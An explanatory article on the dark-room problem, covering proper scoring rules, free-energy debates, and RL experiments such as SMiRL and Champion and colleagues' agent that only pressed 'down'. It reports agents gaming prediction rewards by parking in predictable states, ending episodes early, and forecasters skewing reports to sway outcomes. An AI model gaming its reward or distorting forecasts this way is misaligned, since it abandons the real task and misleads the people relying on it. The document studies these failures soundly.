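# The dark-room problem and other failures of prediction rewards in reinforcement learning

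## What is a prediction reward, and why does it favour predictable places?

A learning system rewarded for predicting well can raise its score by getting better at prediction, or by finding a situation so monotonous that anyone could predict it and staying there. The dark-room problem is that a system that takes the second route stops doing the job it was built for. The name comes from an argument about brains. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the theory that living things act to minimise surprise, and the obvious objection that people and animals do not seek out a dark, unchanging room and stay in it. Some artificial agents do something very similar. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reports language-model agents whose predictions became almost perfectly accurate while their success at the task fell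 to nearly zero.

### Agents, returns and rare rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent repeatedly receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what it has observed. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. During an episode the agent collects rewards, which are numbers computed by the designers' code, and the return is their sum. Training changes the policy so that high returns become more likely. It does this by making the agent more likely to repeat whatever actions came before high reward, whether or not the designers meant to reward them.

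A sparse reward comes rarely, often only at the end of an episode. In one of Wang's test environments, a text simulation of household chores, the agent gets 10 for completing the chore and 0 for failing, after up to 50 steps. Such a reward has the advantage of measuring what the designers care about, but an agent early in training almost never succeeds. Nearly every episode returns zero, so the training algorithm cannot distinguish a near miss from an attempt that made no progress.

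So designers look for a dense reward, one that arrives at every step. Grading each step of the chore is hard, because someone would have to decide how much closer opening a drawer brought the agent to having a clean mug in the cupboard. Predictions are easy to grade, because the agent predicts what it will see after its next action, and a moment later the environment provides the right answer. Wang describes dense supervision of this kind as the common remedy for slow learning under sparse rewards. It is reasonable to hope that an agent that can foresee what it will find in the fridge will be better at kitchen chores.

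A prediction reward depends on how well or how badly the agent predicted what it observed. It is an intrinsic reward, which the code computes from the agent's own model or experience and not from success at the task. The term echoes "intrinsic motivation" in psychology, which *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) places at the centre of spontaneous exploration and curiosity. Designers can reward the agent for accurate predictions (an accuracy reward) or for wrong ones (an error reward). An error reward acts as a form of curiosity, because the agent gets the most reward where it has the most to find out. The dark room is a problem with accuracy rewards.

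### What a good forecast can earn

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what then happened. If the model gave the outcome a probability of 1, the surprise is 0. If it gave 0.5, the surprise is 0.693 (with natural logarithms), and if it gave 0.01, the surprise is about 4.6. The log score is surprise with the sign reversed, so rewarding an agent with the log score penalises it for surprise. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the log score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise when they train language models on text.

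The log score is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. It is proper if a forecaster expects no other report to score better than the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if she expects every other report to score worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, technical report 2005, article 2007) works out the general theory. Its central result can be derived using only a yes-or-no event.

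Let p be the true probability of the event and q the forecast. Under the log score the forecaster earns ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not, so on average she earns

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Now add and subtract the quantity p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The average splits in two:

expected score = G(p) − d(p, q)

where

G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

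The second piece, d, is a divergence, which measures how far the forecast q lies from the truth p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For the log score, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first piece, G, depends only on the event, not on the forecast. For the log score, G is minus the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain an outcome is.

Gneiting and Raftery show that the same split holds for all proper scoring rules except some badly behaved ones, and that G is always convex. A convex curve sags in the middle, so G is highest at one of its ends, a probability of 0 or 1, where the outcome is certain.

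The Brier score gives the same pattern without logarithms. Let x be 1 if the outcome is yes and 0 if it is no. The forecaster receives 1 − (x − q)², where the 1 is added so that the score is never negative. On average she earns 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)². The last term is the divergence and the rest is G. Many practical accuracy rewards are cruder and only count correct answers. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score, and its G is the probability of the more likely outcome. A perfect forecaster, whose q equals p, earns the following on average under each rule.

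| True probability of the event | Log score | 1 − (x − q)² | Counting correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All the forecasters in the table are equally good at their job. The ones with easier events earn more.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9 and a novice first forecasts 0.5. Her average log score is −0.693. If she learns the true probability, her average rises to −0.325. Further learning can't help because the divergence is already zero, so she could gain the remaining 0.325 only by making the event certain. With a fair coin, her forecast of 0.5 is already the best possible. Learning can't improve her score, and she could gain the missing 0.693 only by changing the coin so that its outcome is certain.

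No single strictly proper rule can reward accuracy and also give accurate forecasters the same expected reward however predictable the event is. That would need a flat G, and the theorem requires G to curve. With a flat G, every forecast would get the same reward, so there would be no reason to be accurate. The curvature that rewards honest forecasting also rewards certainty. A designer can still tilt G. Under asymmetric rules, which Gneiting and Raftery also discuss, an event that is certain to happen can score higher than one that is certain not to, and with enough tilt even a coin flip can score higher than the latter. The maximum is still at one of the two certainties, and the designer can only choose which.

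### Forecasters who can touch the event

The people who developed the theory ruled out the second route from the start. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that McCarthy explicitly assumed in a 1956 paper that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her can influence the event. This assumption is reasonable enough for weather forecasting.

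Predictability makes it hard to compare weather forecasters who work in different climates. Gneiting and Raftery warn that a score from one location or season may beat a score from another because the weather there is easier to predict, and that separating ease from skill takes considerable care. Meteorologists responded with skill scores, which measure a forecaster against a reference forecast such as the long-run average for the place. However, Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores of the usual form are generally not proper, even if the underlying scoring rule is. A forecaster doesn't choose the weather she is scored on, but an agent can choose where to go at every step, so it can raise its prediction reward by moving to predictable places.

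A forecaster who can't act herself can still have some of this power if people act on her forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example that goes back to Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker must choose between two actions. The first would bring about the outcome he wants with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.25. The forecaster knows both probabilities and earns the log score on her forecast for whichever action he takes. If she reports honestly, he picks the first action and she averages −0.693. If she instead reports 0.2 for the first action and tells the truth about the second, he picks the second, which is worse for him, and she averages −0.562. Her false forecast is never tested because he doesn't take the first action. Her forecast for the action he takes is exactly right in both cases, so the divergence is zero and her whole gain comes from G.

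Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers who withdraw their money if the forecast frightens them. Three forecasts make themselves true: a 10% chance of a run, 60% and 90%. They prove that a strictly proper rule never ranks the middle of three such forecasts highest. Under the log score the two outer forecasts earn −0.325 each and the middle one about −0.673, so an AI that maximises its score will avoid the 60% forecast but has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, under which the bank will probably survive, to the 90% one. They also show that a forecaster with influence will usually move her report away from the truth. In terms of the split, she accepts a small divergence in exchange for a larger rise in G. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) raised a related worry about prediction markets: a company's internal market on whether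 a product will launch may give somebody a reason to sabotage the launch.

An agent in reinforcement learning has far more direct means. It walks, opens doors, types commands or stands still, and each choice changes which observation comes next and how uncertain that observation is. Over an episode its prediction reward adds up to a sum, step by step, of G minus the divergence, with the true probabilities at each step now depending on where the agent has put itself. Early in training the divergence is large and a better model of the world pays. As the model improves, the divergence shrinks towards zero, and what remains of the reward is G alone, which is to say a payment for being somewhere predictable. There is something odd about this. The better the agent gets at predicting, the less its prediction reward has to do with skill at prediction. (An error reward turns the signs round, so what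 remains after learning is a payment for uncertainty, and a source of pure randomness, a "noisy TV", can hold the agent for good.)

### Parking or working

The following made-up example illustrates how much prediction reward it takes to outweigh a real task. An episode always lasts 50 steps. At each step, the agent earns 0.1 for a fully accurate prediction and proportionately less for a partly accurate one. It earns 10 for completing the task by the end of the episode.

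If the agent keeps facing a blank wall, it predicts what it sees correctly every time and earns 50 × 0.1 = 5. If it works instead, going from room to room and opening things, its average accuracy is 0.6. It then earns 50 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 3 from its predictions, plus an average of 10c from the task, where c is its chance of success. Facing the wall earns more if 3 + 10c is less than 5, that is, if c is below 0.2.

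An expert still does better by working than by parking at the wall. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten earns 12 by working and 5 at the wall. A beginner that succeeds one time in fifty earns only 3.2 by working, so it does better at the wall. The designers added the prediction reward to help beginners, but it draws them away from the task. An agent at the wall also gets no practice, so its chance of success is unlikely to rise past 0.2, the point above which working would earn more.

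In general, the break-even chance of success is the per-step prediction reward, times the number of steps, times the accuracy lost by working, divided by the reward for success. Cutting the prediction reward to a tenth lowers the break-even chance from 0.2 to 0.02. If the agent instead learns to predict its working environment with an accuracy of 0.8, as designers hope, the break-even chance halves to 0.1. In many environments success ends the episode, so an agent that succeeds loses the prediction rewards it would have collected afterwards. This raises the break-even chance from 0.2 to about 0.23 if success comes at step 30.

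Designers sometimes give the agent a small negative reward at every step to discourage loitering. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) reports a case where this penalty was necessary. An agent crosses a maze and does best when an onlooker can guess its next action. Without the penalty, the agent might get stuck repeating the move the onlooker most expected while staying in the same place. In the 50-step example, the same penalty would make no difference, because the parked agent and the working agent would both receive it 50 times. It helps only where finishing the task stops the penalty.

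The arithmetic shows which behaviour earns more reward, but training may not produce that behaviour. An agent may never find the wall, or may get good at the task before it gets good at predicting. The arithmetic also assumes that rewards enter the training update at the size the designers gave them, but some training algorithms rescale them first.

### What counts as a dark room

A dark room, in the sense that matters for reinforcement learning, is a situation or routine so predictable that an agent seeking accuracy stays in it and neglects its task. It need not be a room, or dark. For an agent that works by typing commands, repeating one useless command that always draws the same reply would do. The neglect is part of the definition, though: an agent that waits by an oven because the recipe calls for waiting is doing its job. (The name "Dark-Room" also belongs to an unrelated grid-world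 benchmark, which *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) uses, where an agent searches for an invisible goal.)

In a dark room, the agent's predictions are true and the scorer marks them correctly. This differs from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the machinery that produces its reward, for instance by overwriting the file that stores its score. Wang scored each prediction by fixed rules against the actual next observation, with no second model acting as a judge that the agent could have influenced, and the training runs still collapsed. Putting the scorer out of the agent's reach can prevent tampering, but it does not solve the dark-room problem, because the scorer is already working as written.

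The line between finding a dark room and tampering is not perfectly sharp. An agent might cover its own camera lens, predict blackness and see blackness. Its prediction is true and it has left the scorer alone, so by the definition above it has found a dark room. But it did so by disabling an instrument, which a designer could fairly call tampering too.

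## If brains minimise surprise, why do animals leave dark rooms?

Set out as an argument, the objection that gave the dark room its name runs:

1. Brains act so as to minimise surprise.
2. Nothing surprises a creature less than a dark, unchanging room.
3. A creature that acts to minimise something goes where there is least of it, if it can, and stays.
4. So an animal that finds a dark room should stay there.

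Animals don't stay in dark rooms, so at least one of the first three lines must be false. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith rejects the claim that brains minimise surprise. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes him as writing that dark rooms have limited appeal and are a biological dead end, so perception and action must be for more than reducing surprise. Defenders of the theory keep the claim about brains, and some of them deny that the room is unsurprising. Others say that a brain minimises surprise over a long future, so a quiet moment now matters little.

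### What the theory claims

The theory is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. Beren Millidge, who wrote his doctoral thesis on it, summarises it in *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024) as the claim that, to exist at all, an entity must perform some approximation to Bayesian inference over both its actions and its beliefs. The part of the theory that deals with action is called active inference. The dark room is also a problem for predictive processing, a wider family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its input and works to reduce the error.

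An animal never gets to see the causes of its sensations. It gets a pattern of light and has to infer a fox. Friston credits the animal with a generative model, which gives a probability p to each hidden state s of the world and to each observation o that such a state might produce. The surprise of an observation is then −ln p(o). Computing this exactly is generally intractable, so the animal minimises a substitute, the variational free energy. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula:

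F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here q(s) is what the animal believes about the hidden state, and p(s|o) is what it would believe if it reasoned perfectly from the observation o. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, so the free energy F is never smaller than surprise. The animal can lower F by perceiving better, which brings q(s) closer to p(s|o). It can also lower F by acting, which may bring an observation with a higher p(o).

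### A creature that does not expect the dark

Friston and colleagues wrote their 2012 paper as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark). The answer from Friston's side is that the probabilities p come from the animal's own model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains this most plainly and calls the whole problem a misapprehension. The entropy of an animal's sensations is close to zero in a dark room, but its surprise also depends on its model, which contains prior beliefs from natural selection (such as an aversion to dehydration) and from learning. An animal whose model gives little probability to sitting in the dark is surprised to find itself there. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about humans and adds that a bat might well expect long periods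 in the dark.

As with the log score, average surprise is the entropy of what happens plus the divergence of the model from it. Suppose an animal's model gives probability 0.8 to seeing food, 0.1 to seeing bare ground and 0.1 to seeing darkness. If the animal sees these things at those rates, the divergence is zero and its average surprise is the entropy, 0.64. In the dark room the entropy is zero, but the surprise at every moment is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The animal lowers its surprise by leaving, so the premise that a dark room minimises surprise is false for this animal.

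However, the calculation only works if experience cannot change the animal's expectations. After enough hours in the dark, an animal that updated on its evidence would give darkness a probability near 1. Its surprise would fall to nearly zero, and it would have no reason to leave.

### Desires under another name

In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) argue that the theory cannot appeal to hunger to explain why an animal would leave, because hunger in a dark room is highly predictable. They quote the philosopher Klein, who imagined lying there with his eyes shut and predicted, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." Everyone agrees that he would get up and eat, but his prediction would be very accurate if he stayed, so the theory has to explain why minimising prediction error would make him move.

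The usual explanation of why someone drinks combines a belief (that water quenches thirst) with a desire (to quench it). Predictive processing replaces both with a prediction. A thirsty person predicts that she is drinking, notices that she isn't, and drinks to remove the mismatch. But she could also remove it by predicting that she won't drink, which may well be easier than finding water. Sun and Firestone consider the reply that some predictions can't be revised, but find reasons to doubt it in Klein's work. People go without water when they learn that it is unsafe, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike, apparently by revising the prediction that they will drink. Building these exceptions into the prediction doesn't help much, because people have to learn some of them, such as the rules of a religious fast.

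Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, base their answer on precision, roughly the confidence in a prediction. Predictions about the body's needs have high precision from birth. Others gain it through repetition, as habits do, or through social learning from parents and peers. No prediction always outranks the others, so a hunger striker's commitment can outweigh her prediction that she will eat. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, call this answer elegant and summarise it as a bias towards optimism, in which agents predict full bellies and then act to make the prediction come true.

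Precision explains how a prediction can survive contrary evidence, but it doesn't remove Sun and Firestone's main worry, that expectations of this kind can fit any behaviour. If the hunger striker refuses food, we can say her commitment had more precision, and if she gives in, we can say her hunger did. They compare this to B. F. Skinner's answer when Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and make music alone without any reward. Skinner said that people reinforce themselves, and Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing. Sun and Firestone see the same dilemma in "we leave because we predict that we will not linger".

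The charge is fair against the bare principle, but weaker where someone can find out what an animal expects without watching the behaviour in question. For example, a physiologist can measure the blood sugar level that a body defends, so the claim that the animal expects that level has consequences that could turn out false. It is hard to see what the independent measurement would be for dancing or reading poetry.

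### Does the model have to be accurate?

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, had already questioned an assumption that both sides of this exchange tend to make, that an agent should carry an accurate model of the world. They studied the problem by simulating an agent that runs on active inference. They trace the paradox mainly to this old assumption, which they associate with traditional computational theories of cognition.

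If an animal's model is meant to describe the world accurately, a thirsty animal that keeps predicting water is making a mistake and should correct it. But if the model is meant to guide action, a false prediction can be useful. Similarly, a thermostat's set point of 20 degrees is a bad forecast for a cold house, but the house gets warm because the set point stays fixed. *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019) describes models meant to guide action, which use rough linear approximations of the world or simple couplings between sensing and moving.

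This fits the calculation above, where the dark room became attractive only once the model had become accurate. An animal still needs accurate beliefs about where the fox is, so it has to update at least part of its model from evidence. The simulation can show that active inference allows models that aren't accurate descriptions, but it can't show which of a brain's expectations change with evidence and which stay fixed.

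### The reply from curiosity

In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues give Sun and Firestone a different answer. They argue that because an agent's actions change its future, an agent that must keep prediction error low in the long run has to reduce its uncertainty about the world now. Leaving the room raises its error for a while but lowers it later. Sun and Firestone had anticipated a version of this argument and objected that riding rollercoasters doesn't obviously improve anyone's later predictions. Seth and colleagues grant that their approach may not explain rollercoasters in detail.

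There is a gap in the argument if it rests on long-run error alone. A room that stays dark for ever has a long-run error of zero, and no amount of exploring can improve on that. Exploring pays only if the room will let the animal down in some way (it will be hungry, and its model says that it won't be), or if the animal values information for its own sake. Seth and colleagues appeal to a quantity that covers both, the expected free energy. Here it is in the form that Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, examine, for one future step:

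EFE(π) = − E[ln P(s|o) − ln Q(s|π)] − E[ln P(o)]

The agent looks for the plan π with the lowest value. Q(s|π) is what it predicts about the hidden state if it follows the plan, and P(s|o) is what it will believe once it has seen the outcome. E is the average over the outcomes it predicts. If the agent reaches P(s|o) by updating its own prediction Q(s|π), the first average is the expected information gain, which is how far the observation is likely to move its beliefs. The second average is the preference term. P(o) is high for the observations that the agent "expects" in the optimistic sense. This part of the formula is called a generative model in the literature, but Champion and colleagues remark that it is better understood as a target that encodes what the agent prefers, which is close to conceding Sun and Firestone's point about desires.

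Suppose an animal in a dark room thinks there is a 50% chance of food outside. If it stays, it sees darkness and learns nothing. If it looks out, it sees either food or bare ground, which settles the question and gives an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. The table gives the expected free energy of each choice for four animals with different preferences. The last column assumes the animal has already looked once and found food, so it has nothing more to learn.

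| Preferred probability of darkness, food, bare ground | Stay | First look outside | Go out again, knowing there is food |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 2.30 |

The animal with no preferences looks outside only for the information, which contributes 0.69. For the animal that prefers food, looking is better by 1.73, with 0.69 from information and 1.04 from preference. The animal that strongly prefers the dark never looks. In this set-up, an animal that is indifferent between food and bare ground takes the first look only if its preferred probability of darkness is below one half.

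The animal with a mild preference for the dark looks out once, because the information gain is worth more to it than the discomfort. Then it goes back in and stays, although it now knows that there is food outside. Once it has nothing left to learn, only its preferences could keep it out of the room. A changing world would renew its uncertainty and bring it out again from time to time. The reply from curiosity therefore explains why animals look around, but it still needs the reply from expectations to explain why they don't come back and settle.

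Seth and colleagues also say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics, without having to be added separately. In his thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Millidge summarises their letter as claiming that such exploratory drives are enough to get an agent out of dark rooms. His doctoral research had made him sceptical about where the drives come from. He writes in *A Retrospective on Active Inference* that expected free energy does not follow directly from a standard Bayesian treatment, and that the existing derivations were either incorrect or largely assumed their conclusion. He traces the information term to the choice of objective. An agent that tries to match the distribution of outcomes to a desired distribution will seek information, whereas one that maximises the probability of desired outcomes is an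 ordinary utility maximiser. If Millidge is right, minimising surprise is not enough to make an agent curious, and someone has to give it an objective that includes curiosity.

### An agent that only pressed "down"

Champion and colleagues built agents to test what expected free energy does in practice. Their task uses dSprites, a dataset of simple images that each show a square, an ellipse or a heart. The agent moves the shape up, down, left or right, and has to bring squares to the bottom-left corner and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right. A trial ends when the shape crosses the bottom edge, with a reward that is positive towards the correct corner, zero in the middle and negative towards the wrong corner. If the shape hasn't crossed after 50 actions, the trial ends with a reward of −1.

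The agent consists of several neural networks. An encoder turns the image into a belief about the hidden state, a transition network predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the action, and a critic estimates how good each action is in the long run. Champion and colleagues trained two versions for 500,000 iterations. In one, the critic learned from the reward alone. In the other, it learned from an approximation to expected free energy:

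KL[predicted next state ‖ next state as encoded from the image] − ψ × reward

The number ψ sets the weight of the reward, and the critic prefers low values. The two versions differ only in the KL term, which is supposed to produce the curiosity.

The agent that learned from reward alone solved the task under two of the three rules tested for turning the critic's estimates into actions, scoring 0.99 out of 1 under the better one. The agent that minimised expected free energy failed under all three and scored −0.02. It pressed "down" almost every time. In an earlier version of the work, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) found that its transition network made confident predictions for "down" and very uncertain ones for the other three actions, presumably because the agent had hardly tried them. "Down" was also the best action to repeat. The dataset has as many shapes on the left of the image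 as on the right, so moving them straight down earns zero on average, while repeating any other action lasts until the time limit and earns −1.

Pressing "down" is this agent's equivalent of staying in a dark room. The routine also persists because the agent never gathers the experience that would make the other actions predictable.

To see how strong the pull was, Champion and colleagues let an agent learn from reward alone for 200,000 iterations and then added a fraction of the KL term. Even 1% of it sharply reduced the reward that the agent collected from then on. They also tried keeping the whole term and raising ψ. Large rewards were hard for the original critic to learn, so they gave it more layers. With the larger critic, the agent that minimised expected free energy scored 0.09 at ψ = 1 and 0.94 at ψ = 1,000. It escaped when the preference term was large enough to outweigh the KL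 term, which was meant to make it explore.

The curiosity term had this effect because of how it was approximated. Information gain carries a minus sign in the formula for expected free energy, which the agent minimises, so the agent should seek observations that change its beliefs. The approximation replaces P(s|o) with the encoder's estimate of the state from the image, and holds that estimate fixed while averaging over the states that the agent predicted. This leaves a divergence with a plus sign, which the agent keeps low by seeking observations that leave its beliefs unchanged. The term meant to reward information gain therefore penalises prediction error, and so rewards accuracy.

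Champion and colleagues also found a problem in a simulation that used small probability tables instead of neural networks. The "information" term sometimes rose when it should have fallen, as the final belief came closer to the prediction. This can happen when the agent's perception starts from a different prior than its prediction does. Suppose the agent predicts food with probability 0.9, then gets an observation that tells it nothing, and its final belief is 0.5 because its perception started there. The term is then 0.9 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.1 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.37, but a true expected information gain is never negative. An agent that tries to increase this term will try to see what it predicted.

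The experiment does not refute Seth and colleagues on their own terms, because the agent wasn't maximising information gain. The 2023 version comes closer to testing their claim. In it, Champion and colleagues tried five definitions of the objective, one of which rewards the agent when its prediction is uncertain and its perception is clear, as a proper information gain should. No version with any kind of information-gain term solved the task, but the run with that definition also broke down numerically partway through, so it is weak evidence either way. An earlier active inference agent by Fountas and colleagues, which plans ahead with a tree search, does solve the dSprites task, although Champion and colleagues question the derivation behind it. All these results come from one task with simple images.

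This failure counts against the claim that curiosity follows from the mathematics. The formulation that failed builds on a definition of expected free energy that Champion and colleagues call typical of deep active inference, the branch of the field that uses neural networks. They add that alternative definitions would probably behave better. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, distinguishes four formulations. Knowing that an agent minimises expected free energy is therefore not enough to predict whether it will leave the room, because several definitions are in use and at least one approximation turns curiosity into its opposite.

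### What the replies explain, and what a designer can use

*The Problems with Prediction* suggests treating the dark-room problem as a cluster of related concerns, and the replies answer some of these better than others. The original argument fails to refute the theory, because a creature with fixed expectations of food and warmth would be surprised by a dark room and would leave it to minimise surprise.

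The replies are weaker as an explanation of why animals leave. Natural selection removed the creatures that would stay in the dark and starve, and that explanation was available before anyone described hunger as a failed prediction. Seth and colleagues themselves call the free energy principle a framework, not a testable hypothesis, and want readers to judge it by the specific models it generates, such as models of where people move their eyes to reduce uncertainty. That standard is reasonable, but the principle alone does not meet it, because it does not explain why any animal leaves a room. Millidge now considers the evidence from neuroscience quite weak.

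Unlike a biologist, a designer has to choose the agent's expectations. Champion and colleagues set the preferred probability of an observation in proportion to exp(ψ × reward), so its logarithm is the reward times ψ, plus a constant. An expectation of success built this way is a task reward in different notation. The theory does not determine ψ, and in their experiment the agent failed when ψ was 1 and nearly always succeeded when it was 1,000. Researchers are still studying how to specify such preferences, as in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025).

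An agent that earns a plain accuracy reward has neither of the protections that the theory's defenders describe. Its model learns from whatever it sees, so after a while in the dark it predicts darkness. It also earns no reward for gathering new information. The premises that are doubtful for an animal hold for this agent by construction, and it will stay in the room unless its task reward is large enough to make it leave.

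## When does an agent make its surroundings predictable instead of withdrawing?

An agent rewarded for accurate predictions can look for a dark room, or it can stay where it is and remove whatever is hard to predict. A robot in changeable weather could shut itself in a cupboard, or build a shelter and work there. Both can earn the same accuracy reward, so which one the agent learns depends on how much effort each takes.

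In a made-up example, an agent shares a room with a lamp that is on or off at random, with equal probability, so each step in view of the lamp adds 0.69 nats of surprise. A switch ten steps away turns the lamp off for good, and from a corner four steps away the agent can't see the lamp. The total surprise is 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 nats if the agent walks to the switch and 4 × 0.69 = 2.8 nats if it walks to the corner, since neither place produces any more surprise once the agent arrives. The agent does better by hiding, but only because the corner is closer.

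Now suppose that a faint reflection of the lamp reaches the corner and adds a penalty of 0.05 per step. In an episode of 100 steps, the total penalty for hiding is 2.8 + 96 × 0.05 = 7.6, so the agent does better by turning the lamp off. In an episode of 50 steps, the total is 5.1 and hiding is better again. Changing the surroundings is better than withdrawing when some of the disorder still reaches the agent's hiding place and the episode is long enough for the accumulated penalty to outweigh the effort of making the change.

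### How SMiRL rewards familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to minimise surprise and looked at whether they learned anything useful. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, and the idea comes from the free energy principle. The agent's forecast is a density, a model that gives a probability to each possible state of the environment. In the basic version, each episode goes as follows:

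1. The agent starts with a fresh record of the states it has seen.
2. After each action, the code computes the probability that the density gave to the new state. The reward is the logarithm of that probability.
3. The code adds the new state to the record and refits the density to the whole record.
4. The policy picks the next action. Its inputs are the current state, the parameters of the density and the number of steps so far.

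The reward is r = ln p(s), where p is the density fitted to the earlier states of the same episode. This is the log score, so the average penalty is again the entropy of the actual state distribution plus the divergence of the forecast p from that distribution.

The policy needs the extra inputs in step 4 because the reward for a state depends on the agent's history. The same Tetris board might be familiar in one episode and strange in another, and a policy that received only the board couldn't distinguish the two cases. Including the density's parameters and the step count makes the problem Markovian, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume. This means the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. The policy can also learn to change its own record of visited states. If a robot spends ten steps outdoors and then moves into a shelter,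 the shelter is surprising at first but becomes familiar if the robot stays. Being indoors makes up half of its record after ten steps inside and 90% after ninety.

The densities can be simple. For Tetris, Berseth and colleagues used the fraction of past frames in which each cell of the board held a block. If a cell held a block in a tenth of past frames, the agent gets ln 0.9 = −0.11 for that cell when it is empty and ln 0.1 = −2.30 when it is full. The reward is the sum of these values over all cells.

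A density of this kind does not depend on the order of events. A lamp that switches on and off at every step is perfectly predictable, but the density gives each state a probability of about one half, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.69 each time. SMiRL therefore rewards sameness more than predictability, which gives the agent a reason to stop even changes it could have predicted.

### Falling blocks, fireballs and a haunted house

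In Tetris the pieces keep coming whatever the agent does. Berseth and colleagues used a small version, with three-square pieces and a board four cells wide and ten high. After 3,000 epochs of training on the SMiRL reward alone, the agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost, doing as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Clearing rows keeps the board low, and a low board looks much the same from moment to moment. Agents that sought novelty built ever more varied piles and got worse as training went on.

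Two tasks came from the shooting game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the agent. In one of them, TakeCover, more monsters appear over time. The measure of success was how many fireballs hit the agent, and the SMiRL agents learned to dodge them.

Berseth and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged robot. In one task it started at the edge of a cliff, moving forward at 1 metre per second, and learned to brace against the ground. In another it stood on a platform that moved backwards at the same speed, and learned to jump forward. In a third it stood on a thin pedestal while the simulator pushed it and threw boxes at it, and learned to stay on top. Averaged over 12 training runs, SMiRL reduced falls in all three tasks, while novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

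The haunted house tests whether an agent will accept more surprise now to have less later. Enemies chase the agent through a small grid world, but they can't enter a safe room on the far side. The doors on the way are in different places each episode, so the agent has to search for them and see unfamiliar things. SMiRL on its own didn't explore enough to reach the room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for going to rarely visited places, the agent learned to look for the doors. Its surprise was then higher early in the episode and much lower afterwards.

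These results are weaker evidence that agents will make their surroundings predictable than they first seem, because the tasks rarely make an agent choose between doing that and hiding. In the haunted house, the agent succeeds by withdrawing to a quiet room, and at the cliff it succeeds by stopping. Neither agent is in a dark room as defined earlier, because the designers hoped for this behaviour and chose tasks that count it as success.

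Some of the agents also learned to end episodes early, and Berseth and colleagues had to change the training to prevent it. In Doom, the agents ended episodes as soon as possible because a new episode would return them to a familiar starting state, so Berseth and colleagues made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent could lose quickly by stacking its pieces in a single tower. The Tetris reward is never above zero, so an extra step could lower the agent's total reward but never raise it. Berseth and colleagues changed the set-up so that the board reset after a loss while the episode and the record continued. The agent then learned to clear rows.

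SMiRL can also supplement a task reward. The combined reward is the task reward plus α times the SMiRL reward, with α chosen to make the two terms similar in size. Adding the SMiRL reward sped up learning substantially in the second Doom task, DefendTheLine, and in a task where the robot learned to walk. In both, the surprising events (dying and falling) were also the ones the designers wanted to prevent.

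### Stable and unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if disruptive events keep happening without any purposeful action by the agent. In a stable or static one, little happens until the agent does something specific. To measure the difference, they compare the entropy of the states visited by three agents: one that acts at random, one that seeks novelty and one trained with SMiRL. The relative entropy gap is

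(novelty-seeking − random) + (SMiRL − random).

If the world is already chaotic, seeking novelty adds little entropy and SMiRL can remove a lot, so the gap is negative. If nothing changes unless the agent acts, a random agent already has low entropy, so SMiRL can't reduce it much further and the gap is positive.

| Environment | Novelty-seeking − random | SMiRL − random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom: DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
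| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom: TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Atari: Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
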